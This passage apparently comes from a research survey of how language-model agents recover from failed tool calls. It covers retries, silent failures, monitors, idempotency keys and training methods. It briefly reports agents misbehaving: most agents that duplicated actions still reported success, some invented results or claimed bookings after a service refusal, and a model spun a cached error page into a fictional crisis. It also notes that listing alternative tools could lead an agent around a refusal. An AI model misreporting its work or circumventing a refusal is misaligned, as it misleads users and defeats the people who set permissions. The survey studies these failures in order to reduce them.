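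The paper attributes the loss to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt left it out. This resembles the copying of failed calls that Gumaan measured, and it could produce the kind of harm that Yang's restart model assumes. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding solutions to other tasks made no significant difference.

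A near-identical retry can be a good one, since the right fix may be a single character. Whether anchoring on the failed program hurts depends on how close that program was to being correct. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt, and its final score was 13.8 points lower when it saw its failed programs with a bare notice of failure than when it started afresh. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 71% at the first attempt, and its final score was 1.9 points lower in the same comparison.

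In this study, the test output added nothing measurable to a bare notice of failure. A slightly earlier experiment suggests that this isn't a general rule, even for very small models. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters four more tries in each of 290 cases where they had already failed with eight programs. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Retries in which the model saw only the failed program solved 8, and retries in which it also saw the execution results solved 26. The execution results made up for the harm of showing the program, but gave no advantage over starting again.

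### Newer models and feedback that names the fault

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models in October 2026. Each model had to write programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as packing items into as few bins as possible. The task specified a method for splitting the problem into smaller parts that exchange information. A program passed if it ran within 60 seconds, gave a valid solution within 1% of the best possible result, did not label a solution "optimal" without proof, and was judged by GPT-6 Astra to use the required method.

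Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed, and the researchers retried each failure in two ways. A fresh attempt started from the original task. In a reflection retry, the same model diagnosed the failure from the code, its output and the judge's explanation, then wrote a new version using the old code and its own advice.

| Retries allowed | Failures recovered with reflection | Failures recovered with fresh attempts |
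|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 of 119 | 67 of 119 |
| 2 | 110 of 119 | 83 of 119 |
| 9 | 117 of 119 | 110 of 119 |

The average doesn't show how much the effect of reflection differed between models. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of the 81 problems with reflection and 61 with fresh attempts. GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with reflection and 76 with fresh attempts.

Claude Sonnet 5's most common mistake was to call a solution optimal without proving it. The original instructions prohibited this, but the model did it in all ten fresh attempts at one problem about cutting stock material. When the judge explained the mistake, the model corrected it on the first reflection retry. Across all models, 41 of 44 reflection retries succeeded after the judge had rejected the method.

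Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures came from missing the target result. The feedback in those cases was just that the result had to improve, with no explanation of what was wrong with the program. Across all models, reflection retries succeeded after only 25 of 64 such failures.

The comparison matches the number of attempts but not the number of tokens. All nine models that needed retries and whose token counts could be compared used more tokens with reflection than without it. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, averaged 133,000 tokens per problem with reflection and 105,000 without.

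The table allows a rough correction for this. Even if one reflection retry used as many resources as two fresh attempts, reflection would still be ahead, by 94 recoveries to 83. But that lead depends on the rule about unproven claims. When Cheng and colleagues recalculated their results with those claims counted as passes if the solution was otherwise good enough, one reflection retry recovered 76 of 97 failures and two fresh attempts recovered 78.

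Each reflection retry used the old code, the judge's explanation and the model's own advice together, so the design doesn't separate their effects. A fresh attempt with only the judge's explanation would have been a useful control. It might have worked as well as reflection for Claude Sonnet 5, whose main problem was one overlooked rule.

### What decides the outcome

The value of feedback depends on whether it contains information the model would otherwise miss. If the model keeps making the same mistake, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, its chance of success is close to zero on every fresh attempt, so the formula for independent attempts predicts little gain from retrying. One sentence that names the mistake can help more than many retries. If the model's mistakes vary between attempts and the feedback is only "wrong", a fresh attempt is usually the better choice for a small model.

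Stronger models get more out of feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five attempts guided by error messages with five programs written from scratch on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh programs (79.9% vs. 76.8%), Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3% vs. 90.9%), and Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both. The repairs used greedy decoding and the fresh programs used random sampling, so feedback was not the only difference.

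Arimbur also reports that repair used about half as many tokens for those two larger models. That saving is a doubtful guide to practice because repair stopped at the first success, while the other method apparently wrote five programs for every problem, including the many that a single program would have solved. A harness with tests could also stop fresh attempts at the first success.

A fresh attempt can reuse work from the failed one. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a small model to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail. With Qwen3.6-27B, agents solved 66.6% of a set of real software issues when every run was allowed to finish. Stopping doubtful runs and restarting from scratch raised the rate only to 66.8%, partly because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The rate rose to 71.8% when the new run could also inspect the old edits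 and apply or ignore them. The new transcript left out the earlier conversation, so the agent could use the old edits without reading the reasoning behind them.

Clearing the conversation may also help when the model switches modes. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a local model made four quick attempts at each programming exercise, then switched to a slower reasoning mode for the exercises it hadn't solved. When it started a fresh conversation at the switch, it solved 21 of the 24 remaining exercises in one run and 17 of 23 in another. When it kept the old conversation, it solved 15 or 16 of the 24 to 26 remaining exercises in each of three runs. The paper describes the benefit as likely but modest.

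Specific feedback helps most when the budget allows only one or two retries, because fresh attempts gradually catch up, as they did in DecompGym. With a larger budget, an agent can also combine the methods. Olausson and colleagues' results favour starting with several different drafts and repairing each once, rather than repairing one draft many times.

For long tasks, the cost of starting again depends on how much work the agent has already done. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, interrupted multi-step tasks with a temporary fault and measured

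energy per success = (*S* + *R*) / *p*

where *S* is the energy already spent, *R* is the expected energy of the recovery and *p* is its chance of success. After an early fault, Qwen3 30B used 22% less energy per success by starting again than by continuing, because it completed 112 of 120 tasks instead of 91. After a late fault, continuing used 24% less.

A third option was to return to the start of the interrupted turn, restoring both the transcript and the tools' data. After a late tool error, this used 1,439 joules per success, compared with 1,510 for continuing and 1,833 for starting again. The difference from continuing could be due to chance, but returning to the start of the turn was the best single policy across the faults tested on this model. It works only if the harness can undo the tools' actions since the turn began, which is possible for a calendar entry but not for a sent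 email.

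## When rewriting the input is the wrong response

Rewriting a tool input helps only if a different input would have worked. It won't fix a time-zone bug in a calendar tool, end an outage or overturn a refusal. An agent that doesn't notice a failure won't try to fix it, and one that misidentifies the cause may break a correct input.

### Wrong results that look normal

Sun and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024 with a broken calculator. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and put the calculator's result in the prompt after changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models were free to work out the answer themselves. The table gives the percentage of problems they got right.

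| Model | Best score without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 99 | 23 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 98 | 76 | 82 |
| Command-R | 63 | 86 | 16 | 14 |
| Command-R+ | 77 | 94 | 57 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90 | 98 | 84 | 90 |

Models tended to copy the calculator's wrong result and invent a justification for it. Warning the models that the tool could be wrong and asking them to verify its output more than doubled GPT-3.5's score but did not improve Command-R's. The first column gives the best score from three prompts, one of which included worked examples, so it somewhat exaggerates the harm. When the broken-calculator prompt also included worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 87% without a warning, though Command-R scored only 11%.

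The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's result. Without a warning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of results correctly in a set where half were right. The larger models rejected most wrong results, even for problems they could not solve themselves. But warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results.

The second test used mistakes that tools made on their own. In ALFRED, a simulated home, a robot relies on an object detector to name what its camera sees and an action planner to choose its next move. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at the camera image and accepted or rejected each tool's output. The researchers scored them with F1, which falls when a model misses faults or raises false alarms.

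Without written reasoning, Gemini's score on the planner rose from 49 to 55 with the warning, and to 63 with a checklist of the ways the planner usually fails. GPT-4o's score hardly changed (43, 42 and 44). On the object detector, the warning changed each model's score by at most a point. Both models also rejected many detections whose mistakes did not matter to the task. A warning probably helps more with arithmetic because the model can redo the calculation, but it can't easily tell from a picture whether the robot is close enough to pick up a pillow.

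In October 2026, Kraishan reported a test of six newer models on 24 whole tasks with several steps, such as booking travel or managing files. Across 1,920 trials, agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud failure, 58.8% of trials with a silent one, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. Given that false alarm rate, agents probably flagged some of the silent failures by chance. Detection rates for the three loud faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were within one percentage point of each other. Another model judged detection from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as missing it.

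The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models detected failures 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally often. The difference in detection was clearest for Qwen3 and smallest for DeepSeek. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the reasoning models were limited to 2,048 reasoning tokens, but these results give no reason to expect a reasoning model to be safer when tools fail.

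Kraishan also told the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. They detected 59.6% of silent failures with this instruction, compared with 60.6% without it. Sun and colleagues' models had only one result to judge, while these agents had to notice a fault in the middle of a longer task. The wording of the instruction may matter too. In *When Tools Fail*, a longer prompt warned agents that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on tasks with faults from 21.9% to 42.0%, still well below its 77.0% with working tools.

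Silent failures did little harm to recovery in Kraishan's tests, although agents in *PlanBench-XL* often passed the wrong values to later calls. After a silent failure, Kraishan's agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. But Kraishan altered only what the agent read, not the underlying records, so an agent could leave every record correct and still give the user a wrong number.

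In a worse example from a real system, a logging bug saved an error page in a cache, and a model later read the page as source material. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it to its user as a routine digest. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes this case and 21 other incidents in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. A person reading the output was the first to catch about 70% of the silent failures, some of them after weeks. That share is weak evidence of how well automatic checks work in general, because Wu included only incidents that these checks missed at first.

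### Finding out what is broken

Even when an agent notices a failure, it often responds wrongly. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks whose tools had faults, including crashes, renamed fields and conflicting answers from two sources. Every task could still be solved, but the best model solved only 51.3%. After a first failure, agents used the same tool again in their next step 44% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. This is sensible after a timeout but useless if the tool is permanently broken. Models that retried often were not consistently better or worse than models that switched tools, which suggests that the right choice depends on the fault.

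To test this, Tian and colleagues had five models retry the tasks they had failed in a sample of 200. Ten more rounds of interaction raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short hint about the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points and recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, solved 84.0% of the sample with the hint and 52.0% with the extra rounds.

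The researchers could write an accurate hint because they had planted the fault, and they gave it only after the agent had failed. An agent in ordinary use isn't told what the fault is or that it has failed. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct diagnosis helps, but doesn't show how an agent could make one.

Knowing that a tool has failed is also not enough when the agent has to find a replacement. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models in *When Tools Fail* with the prompt that warned about failures.

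| | Explicit error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent fault | 38.1% | 17.6% |

For a permanent fault, recovery meant using another tool, or stopping if no other tool was available. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher when tools worked, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher.

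Replacing a tool can also require a different series of calls. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of PlanBench-XL's shopping tasks with no tools blocked, about 30% when only one working route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. In the failed runs with blocked tools, agents made 71.1% of their unproductive calls after they had found a tool that would have moved the task forward. Having agents continue after a wrong answer added less than five points for most models.

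### Attaching a notice to a suspicious result

If agents respond well to explicit errors, ordinary code could help by making some silent failures explicit. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a checker that learns what a tool's results normally look like from fault-free runs of other tasks. It keeps only properties that held in every run, such as a price being positive, a status being one of a few words, or the reply repeating part of the request. When a new result violates one of these properties, the checker leaves the result in place and adds a notice that the agent can ignore. The notice gives the violated property and lists other tools that could do the job.

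Suppose the calendar's reply normally repeats the requested date, and the monitor learned this before the time-zone bug appeared. The monitor can then flag the bug when the assistant asks for 8 December and the reply is dated the 7th. It would not catch a booking for 15 December when the user meant the 8th, because the date in the reply would match the date in the call.

On 80 hard ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, the notices raised the average completion rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a simulated online shop where the tool returned an impossible order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 50 tasks with the notice and 6 without it. When the payment total did not match the items, it completed 35 of 50 either way.

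The list of tools seems to produce the benefit. When the researchers removed it but kept the description of the problem, the completion rate fell back to its level without notices, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Ray and Goyal found a similar pattern in text games, where a list of valid commands helped far more than the location of the error. A general caution worked about as well as naming the specific property, although the test was too small to detect differences under about 18 points.

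A monitor can detect only faults that break a property it has learned. The monitor caught about 80% of the silent failures built into ToolMaze but only about 46% of a set based on Wu's incidents. In a breakdown of the second set, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. It would probably have trouble detecting a wrong date in an otherwise normal email. The notices did not change the completion rate on the second set, where agents already finished about two-thirds of the tasks despite the faults.

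In 114 fault-free runs, the monitor sent 16 unnecessary notices, and agents completed 74 tasks both with and without it. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so an unnecessary notice may occasionally mislead an agent.

### Temporary faults

When a fault is temporary, an agent should send the same input again, usually after a short wait. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks in which each call had a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, up to a limit. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

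The chance that repeating a call will work depends on the tool and the error. Chen and colleagues therefore gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a record of how often agents had recovered from each error with each tool, along with possible alternatives and rules for when to retry or stop. When some tools failed, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9%, compared with 64.3% when every tool worked. The researchers updated the record after each task using the benchmark's evaluation, which an agent in real use would not have.

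Repeating a call is riskier when the call changes something. If a payment goes through and the reply is lost, a retry "is not a correction; it is a duplication", as Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put it in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. But several different events look the same to the agent. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists what may have happened when a call times out.

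| What happened to the request | Right response |
|---|---|
| It never ran | Check, then repeat the call |
| It ran, but the reply was lost | Check, then leave it alone |
| It is still running | Repeat with the same key (explained below), or wait and ask a person |
| It completed half of a batch | Check, then send only the missing items |

Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for payments, email, social media and other work, and told them to perform every action exactly once. When the action had run and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had run before trying again. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the first request was still running, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found no sign of the action and sent the request again, and then the first request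 finished.

More careful checking can't fully solve this. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time *T* when the first request never ran, which it can do only by sending a second one. Let δ be the delay before a slow request takes effect, and λ the further delay before its effect shows up in a search. If

δ > *T* + λ

then the agent sees exactly the same thing while it is deciding as it would if the request had never run. It sends the second request, and later the first one takes effect as well. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long, plus λ, before checking. Few services do. In Li's tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour of waiting prevented fewer duplicates than a change to the services themselves.

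That change is to add an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent or harness attaches to a request. The service acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so an agent can safely repeat a call without knowing what happened to the first one. When Li made every action that changes data accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had first called without a key or changed the key when it retried. It is safer for the harness to create the key and reuse it for retries.

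Mansoor and colleagues combine keys with checking in a wrapper around each tool:

1. Send the call with a key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, return it.
3. If the outcome is unclear, wait and then look up whether the action took effect.
4. If it did, report success. If it did not, send the same call with the same key. If the lookup is inconclusive, wait and look again.

The lookup has to check everything the action should have done, because an invoice, for example, may exist but have no amount. The published pseudocode never reads the reply to its last retry, so it reports failure even if that retry worked. One more check at the end would fix this.

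Some actions need no key because a second run changes nothing. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" twice has the same effect as doing it once, but adding a comment twice leaves two comments. A harness that retries every failed call makes no distinction between these actions. In Li's tests, automatic retries hidden from the model cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. The user may not hear about the mistake either, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

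### Refused requests

When a service denies permission, the agent should accept the decision and stop, because the call may already be correct and rewriting the input would not fix the problem. The agent should tell the user which action the service refused, what it had already done and what remains undone. For example, if the agent has found a free time for the review but can't add it to a colleague's calendar, it should say so and let the user decide what to do next. It must not claim that the review is booked or invent the missing results, as some agents did in Woo and colleagues' coding test.

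A harness should handle a refusal differently from a broken tool. If a weather service returns impossible temperatures, a list of alternative tools is useful. After a refusal, the same list could lead the agent to find another way to do what someone has decided it may not do, so the harness should leave the list out and tell the agent to stop and report the refusal.

Benchmarks give developers little evidence about this behaviour. Chen and colleagues created tasks in which every route was blocked and the agent should hand over to a person, but they left these tasks out of their main scores because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. *When Tools Fail* gives credit for stopping, but only when no other tool could complete the task. The tool faults it tests are technical, so an agent earns full marks for switching tools whenever it can. Developers therefore cannot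 tell from a high score whether the agent would respect a refusal when another tool was available.

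## Training models to recover from failed calls

Error messages, lessons and hints help a model only while they are in its prompt. Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the model may respond better to a failed call without new instructions each time. Most published experiments use open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, partly because training larger ones is expensive.

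### Why successful examples are not enough

The simplest way to teach tool use is imitation, in which developers train the model to predict each next token in transcripts of completed tasks. If every call in those transcripts succeeds, the model gets no practice at responding to errors. Its own first mistake then produces a transcript unlike any it saw in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Su, Wan and colleagues observe in *Failure makes the agent stronger* that models trained on single calls tend to repeat their mistakes after a failure.

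*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu et al., 2025) measured the gap between completing tasks and recovering from failures, using simulated tasks with planted faults such as timeouts and malformed outputs. Training on successful runs raised Gemma-3-12B's task success from 23.6% to 57.4%, but the share of failures it recovered from rose only from 23.75% to 32.76%. After the same training, Qwen-2.5-14B completed more tasks (60.4%, up from 37.5%) but recovered from a slightly smaller share of failures (33.5%, down from 37.7%). Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, as its recovery rate rose from 21.8% to 49.2%.

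PALADIN adds failures to the training data. The researchers inserted errors into existing runs, cut each run off at the failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery, which could mean retrying, reformatting the call, switching tools or stopping. This gave them more than 50,000 transcripts. They then trained the models to minimise

loss = imitation loss + λ × recovery loss

where the recovery loss covers only the tokens of the corrective steps, and λ sets their extra weight.

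Gemma's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract gives 89.86%, apparently with two digits swapped). Part of the rise comes from PALADIN looking up each error during the task in a bank of about 55 examples and retrieving a suitable response. Without the lookup, Gemma recovered from 61.4% of failures, so training contributed roughly 38 of the 66 points. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so a high score partly measures agreement with GPT-5's criteria for a good recovery.

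### Reinforcement learning and group comparisons

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. Several of the methods below build on *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each one with the group's average. The *advantage* of attempt *i* is

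*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − μ) / (σ + ε)

where *Rᵢ* is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training strengthens the tokens of the successes and weakens those of the failures.

GRPO has two weaknesses when calls fail often. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so a mistake in the last call penalizes the correct calls before it.

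### Rewarding only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained models to write better reflections, the texts that Reflexion uses between attempts. The method works like this:

1. The model attempts a task, and a validator accepts or rejects the result.
2. After a rejection, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. It tries again with that explanation in the conversation.
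4. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the explanation. The advantage of all other tokens is set to zero, including those of the successful call.

The training was meant to teach reflection in general rather than the answers to particular tasks. The researchers tested it on 12,000 function-calling requests, each with one to eight tools to choose from. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference call. The table gives the percentage correct, followed by the share of first-attempt failures that the retry fixed, calculated from those percentages.

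| Model | Untrained, first try | Untrained, after retry | Trained, first try | Trained, after retry | Failures fixed by the retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 3% → 8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 9% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 17% → 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 47.5 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 5% → 7% |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one without this training, which scored 76.6% after its retry. But most of the improvement came on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. Retries clearly improved only for the two Qwen models, and they still left at least 80% of failures unfixed in every model. The failures that remained after training were probably harder, which may hide some of the gain in retries.

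Learning to explain wrong tool calls may simply have taught the models about tool calls. The larger Qwen model, for example, made parameter errors in 22.7% of requests, down from 27.2%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practising reflection improved the models' reasoning in general, but their other tests don't support this, because the function-calling models' scores on two mathematics tests stayed within about 0.6 points of where they started.

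### Practising the recovery itself

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning to train the corrected call directly. Their method, Fission-GRPO, has three stages:

1. **Explore.** The model makes eight attempts at each request, and ordinary GRPO updates it.
2. **Intercept failures.** Training code picks out the failed calls and adds an error message to each. Fixed messages cover format errors. For a well-formed call with the wrong content, a second model writes the message.
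3. **Sample recoveries.** The model makes several new attempts from the conversation, the failed call and the error message. GRPO compares these attempts with one another and updates the model again.

If all eight attempts at the calendar request contain `date='next Tuesday'`, ordinary GRPO can't learn from them, because it learns by comparing attempts and all eight fail in the same way. Once the transcript includes a message about the date format, some of the new attempts may contain `2026-12-08`, and the model can learn from the difference between those and the attempts that still fail. The method uses the most recent failures first, so the model practises on mistakes it still makes. A fixed collection of errors would go out of date as the model improved.

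The main test was the multi-turn part of BFCL, a standard function-calling benchmark. The second was TAU-Bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, BFCL | 7.8 | 17.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 19.4 | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL | 28.8 | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, TAU-Bench retail | 19.1 | 20.0 | 37.4 |
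| Qwen3-8B, TAU-Bench retail | 35.7 | 39.1 | 51.3 |

On BFCL, Fission-GRPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model's recovery after an error by 5.7 percentage points over GRPO, and its success without any error by 1.75 points. Most of the gain was in recovery, unlike in Reflect, Retry, Reward. In one file-handling task, the untrained model repeated invalid calls and the GRPO model invented a parameter, while the Fission-GRPO model searched for the missing file before trying again. Fission-GRPO also scored 2.4 and 5.0 points higher than GRPO when both methods made the same number of updates, so extra training doesn't explain the result.

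The content of the error message mattered more than the extra practice. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every message with the same generic warning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.0%, and its gain over GRPO was less than a third of the full method's gain.

However, the model that writes the messages is given the correct call, so it could reveal the answer. Two annotators judged that 96 of 100 messages did not reveal it. Their standard may be too lenient, because the paper gives "parameter status expects value OPEN" as an example of a non-revealing message. Real tools return messages like that when a parameter accepts only certain values, but a calendar tool could never report that the user meant the 8th.

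### Corrected actions, good beginnings and better first attempts

Restarting a long task after every failure wastes the steps that went well. In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model identify the turn where an attempt went wrong and restart from there with written guidance. They then join the original beginning to the corrected continuation and delete the guidance before training, so the model has to learn to act correctly without it. They exclude the shared beginning from training, since it is the same in the original and corrected attempts, and give successful attempts up to three times their usual weight.

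With Qwen2.5-1.5B, R3L scored 0.928 on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 0.663 on WebShop, compared with 0.720 and 0.614 for GRPO. Removing the reflection and retry lowered the scores to 0.894 and 0.628, so most of the advantage over GRPO on ALFWorld came from other parts of the method. Removing the extra weight on successes instead lowered the ALFWorld score more, to 0.881. Shi and colleagues also ran their own version of Reflect, Retry, Reward, which beat GRPO on ALFWorld (0.878) but not on WebShop (0.559).

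PivoARL, the method in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also restarts from the first wrong turn, but it gives the steps before that turn a share of the credit when the retry succeeds. The mistaken steps get no credit. The reflection earns its own reward and stays in the prompt for later attempts.

In Minesweeper, Qwen3-4B trained with PivoARL won 78.1% of games within three attempts. That fell to 61.5% when each retry started from the beginning, 54.6% without the rule that stops mistaken steps from receiving credit, and 50.5% without the reflection. First attempts improved less. PivoARL won 48.4% of games on the first try, compared with 42.2% for GiGPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, and was slightly behind GiGPO on WebShop (66.7% against 67.9%). Both R3L and PivoARL need an environment that can be reset to a point partway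 through an attempt.

If the agent will get only one attempt in use, the lesson has to improve that attempt. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, let the model read its own reflection and use it to score an attempt written without the reflection. Each token's reward is

*r* = log *p*(token | reflection, task, earlier tokens) − log *p*(token | task, earlier tokens)

Each token gets a positive reward if the reflection makes it more likely and a negative reward if the reflection makes it less likely, so the model gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Liu and colleagues report better results than R3L, but their 76.8% on ALFWorld with an 8-billion-parameter model is well below the score Shi and colleagues report for R3L with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The set-ups evidently differ too much to compare scores across the papers.

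Light, Cui and colleagues (September 2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, go furthest in separating explanation from action. They had Qwen3.5-4B attempt software issues and explain each attempt in writing, successful or not, then trained it on the text of the explanations alone. They used no reward and did not include the explanations in later attempts.

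On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model's score rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The methods differ by only six issues, but the one using explanations also took less time per update. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the untrained model scored 23.9% and GRPO 25.3%. The paper reports 26.8% for its own method in the abstract but 29.0% in the body.

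The result was 49.2% whether or not the model was told if its attempt had passed. The agent had usually run its own tests, so the transcript already contained evidence about the result. Training on a fixed set of old attempts and explanations gave 48.0%. Light and colleagues also trained the model on single issues that it had failed 64 times out of 64, where GRPO would have no successes to compare with the failures. After 40 updates, it solved two of these issues 1.75% and 3.29% of the time, an improvement but still too low to be useful.

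| Method | What training reinforces | Is the reflection in the prompt in later use? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | The reflection, if the retry succeeds | Only for a second attempt |
| Fission-GRPO | Good calls made after an error message | No |
| R3L | Mainly the corrected actions, without the guidance | No |
| PivoARL | Steps before the mistake, the retry and the reflection | Only for later attempts |
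| SRPO | Tokens that the reflection makes more likely | No |
| Light and colleagues' method | The explanation, whatever the outcome | No |

### Changing the description instead of the model

Developers who cannot train a model can still use its failures to improve its general instructions and tool descriptions. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the two together. The method runs the agent on a small batch of requests with known correct calls, and a model diagnoses the errors and proposes edits. Rules that many tools share, such as date formats, go into the general instructions. The method keeps a new version only if that version scores better on the batch and at least matches the best earlier version on a separate set of requests.

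In one example, the agent confused `get_all_countries` with `get_countries_list`. In the edited descriptions, `get_countries_list` is for questions about investing and `get_all_countries` is for everything else. If the two tools do much the same thing, this rule may fit the benchmark's labels better than it fits what the tools do.

On a company dataset with 124 tools and four training examples per tool, GPT-5 wrote a fully correct call for 70.5% of requests with the original text, 80.7% when an earlier method, GEPA, improved the prompt, and 85.2% with JTPRO. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 46.5% to 66.8%. With about 1,000 tools from a public dataset, GPT-5's rate rose from 62.4% to 73.6%.

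These edits prevent errors but don't teach a model to recover from them. JTPRO never runs the tools, so it can't learn from their real error messages, and Ghoshal and colleagues did not test tasks where one call depends on the result of another. Still, when a mistake in a tool's arguments keeps recurring, improving the tool's description is the sensible first step, because a developer can read the description, correct it and use it with a commercial model.

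### New tools and new kinds of error

The best evidence that recovery training carries over to new tools comes from Fission-GRPO. Zhang and colleagues trained models on invented tools from 11 fields and tested them on the customer-service tools of TAU-Bench and its successor. Across three model sizes and five sets of tasks, Fission-GRPO beat plain GRPO in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in one, though other GRPO variants did better than Fission-GRPO in some cases. *ToolReflection* (2025) also reports gains on unfamiliar tools after training models on their own errors and corrections.

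Evidence about recovery from unfamiliar errors is weaker. The PALADIN paper reports recovery rates of 79.8% to 96.1% on errors left out of its example bank, but these rates are identical to its main results for all four models. Its abstract, however, says that performance on unseen tools fell to 95.2% of the usual level. Unless the researchers explain the match, readers can't use these rates to judge how well PALADIN handles new errors.

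A model may also learn to rewrite every failed call. Fission-GRPO takes its errors from the model's own wrong calls, so a better call always exists, and the model gets no practice at repeating a correct call after a timeout or stopping after a refusal. PALADIN's training data includes both situations, so its mix of failures is closer to what an agent encounters in use.

### When the success check is incomplete

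Bensal and colleagues could compare every call with the right answer. For tasks without reference answers, they suggest checking whether the call returned a valid response. Under that check, booking the review for 15 December would count as a success. The model would also never learn from the silent tool errors that Sun and colleagues describe, because those errors would pass the check and trigger no reflection. Training could even reward a harmful fix. If the calendar rejects an unknown calendar name, a reflection that recommends leaving the name out would earn a reward when the retry put the event in the default calendar.

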